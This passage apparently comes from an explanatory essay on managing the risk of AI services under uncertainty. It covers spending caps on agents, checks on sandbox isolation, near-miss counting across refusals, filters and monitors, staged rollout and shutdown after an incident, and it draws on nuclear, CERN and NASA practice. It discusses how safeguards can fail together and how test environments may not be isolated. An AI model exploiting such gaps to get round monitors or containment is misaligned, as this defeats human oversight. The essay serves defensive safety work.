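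Observer selection can also distort evidence about AI risk in less extreme cases. If a regulator surveys AI services that are still operating and finds that none has caused a disaster, this is weak evidence that such services are safe, because a service that had caused one would probably have closed. The regulator would need records of every service that ever opened.

The total harm from all causes limits how much harm a service can have contributed to, even through causes nobody has identified. Suppose police and insurers record 40 computer break-ins a year of the kind the invented company worries about. No matter how its safeguards fail, the service can't have contributed to more than 40 recorded break-ins. This bound is valid for that year, apart from break-ins that nobody detected, but it is 400 times the threshold and doesn't apply to the next model.

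### Limiting the damage

A company that can't bound the probability of a failure may still be able to bound its consequences. If an AI agent can pay only from an account with £1,000 in it and no credit, it can't lose more than £1,000 through payments, whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or something nobody has considered. The company still needs to know that the agent has no other way to pay, and the limit doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

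Such limits are also assumptions and can be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that test environments it had assumed were isolated were not. A developer can check isolation directly by trying to reach the outside world from inside the environment, and repeat the check after every change. This is easier than listing everything a model might do, although testers may still miss a way out.

Nuclear regulators combine several defences because no single one is certain to work. The NRC considers a plant's layers of defence, safety margins, monitoring and compliance with existing rules. Drouin and colleagues recommend combining monitoring with feedback and corrective action. An operator requesting a change can also narrow the request or add measures to compensate for the uncertainty.

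Monitoring can reveal an effect before anyone has identified its cause. Bailey gives an example from CERN's Large Electron Positron collider. In its first five years, nobody suspected that local trains could affect measurements of a particle's mass. Better monitoring then showed unexpected changes in the collider's magnetic field, and a long investigation traced them to electric current leaking from the railway.

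Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. The NRC analyses operating events at American plants to see how close they came to damaging a reactor core, and reports on them every year. The invented company could count attempts that get past the refusals and the filter and are stopped only by the monitor. It should see about one a year if the safeguards fail independently, and about four if 1% of attempts are hard for every safeguard, as in the earlier example with 0.8 successes a year.

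Four near misses in a year would be a strong warning, because the independent model would produce that many only about 2% of the time. But a weakness that defeats all three safeguards at once produces no near misses of this kind, so the first sign would be a successful attack, if the company noticed it.

Staged deployment limits how much can go wrong before the company reacts. At full scale, the service receives about 190 harmful attempts a week. If the company needs a week to discover a problem and close the service, a new attack method that always works could succeed about 190 times. If the company first opens the service to 1% of its users, and they make 1% of the attempts, the method could succeed about twice. An attacker could defeat this plan by sending many attempts during the first stage, unless the company also limits the number of requests.

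A small first stage also provides little evidence. At that scale, the service would receive only 100 harmful attempts in a year, and a weakness that affects 1 attempt in 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of appearing. The company can't treat a first stage without incidents as proof that the next one is safe, so it has to keep its limits and monitoring in place as it expands.

The company can bound the average number of successes without knowing the success rate if it closes the service after the first success it detects. If each success has at least a 50% chance of leading to closure before the next, the average total is at most two, however many unknown weaknesses the service has. The shared weakness from the earlier example would then lead to at most two successes on average in total, instead of ten every year. The bound is still far above the threshold of 0.1 a year, and it fails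 if the company can't detect successes that use an unfamiliar method.

Repairs can also protect against unidentified causes. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit so astronauts could look for damage from foam and try to repair it before returning. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this also protected the crew against tiny meteoroids and space debris, because the inspection looked for damage whatever its cause.

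None of this is enough when a single failure would cause irreversible harm. If one attack could kill thousands of people, closing the service afterwards would be too late. The company would need a limit that works before the first successful attack, such as leaving the dangerous ability out of the service.
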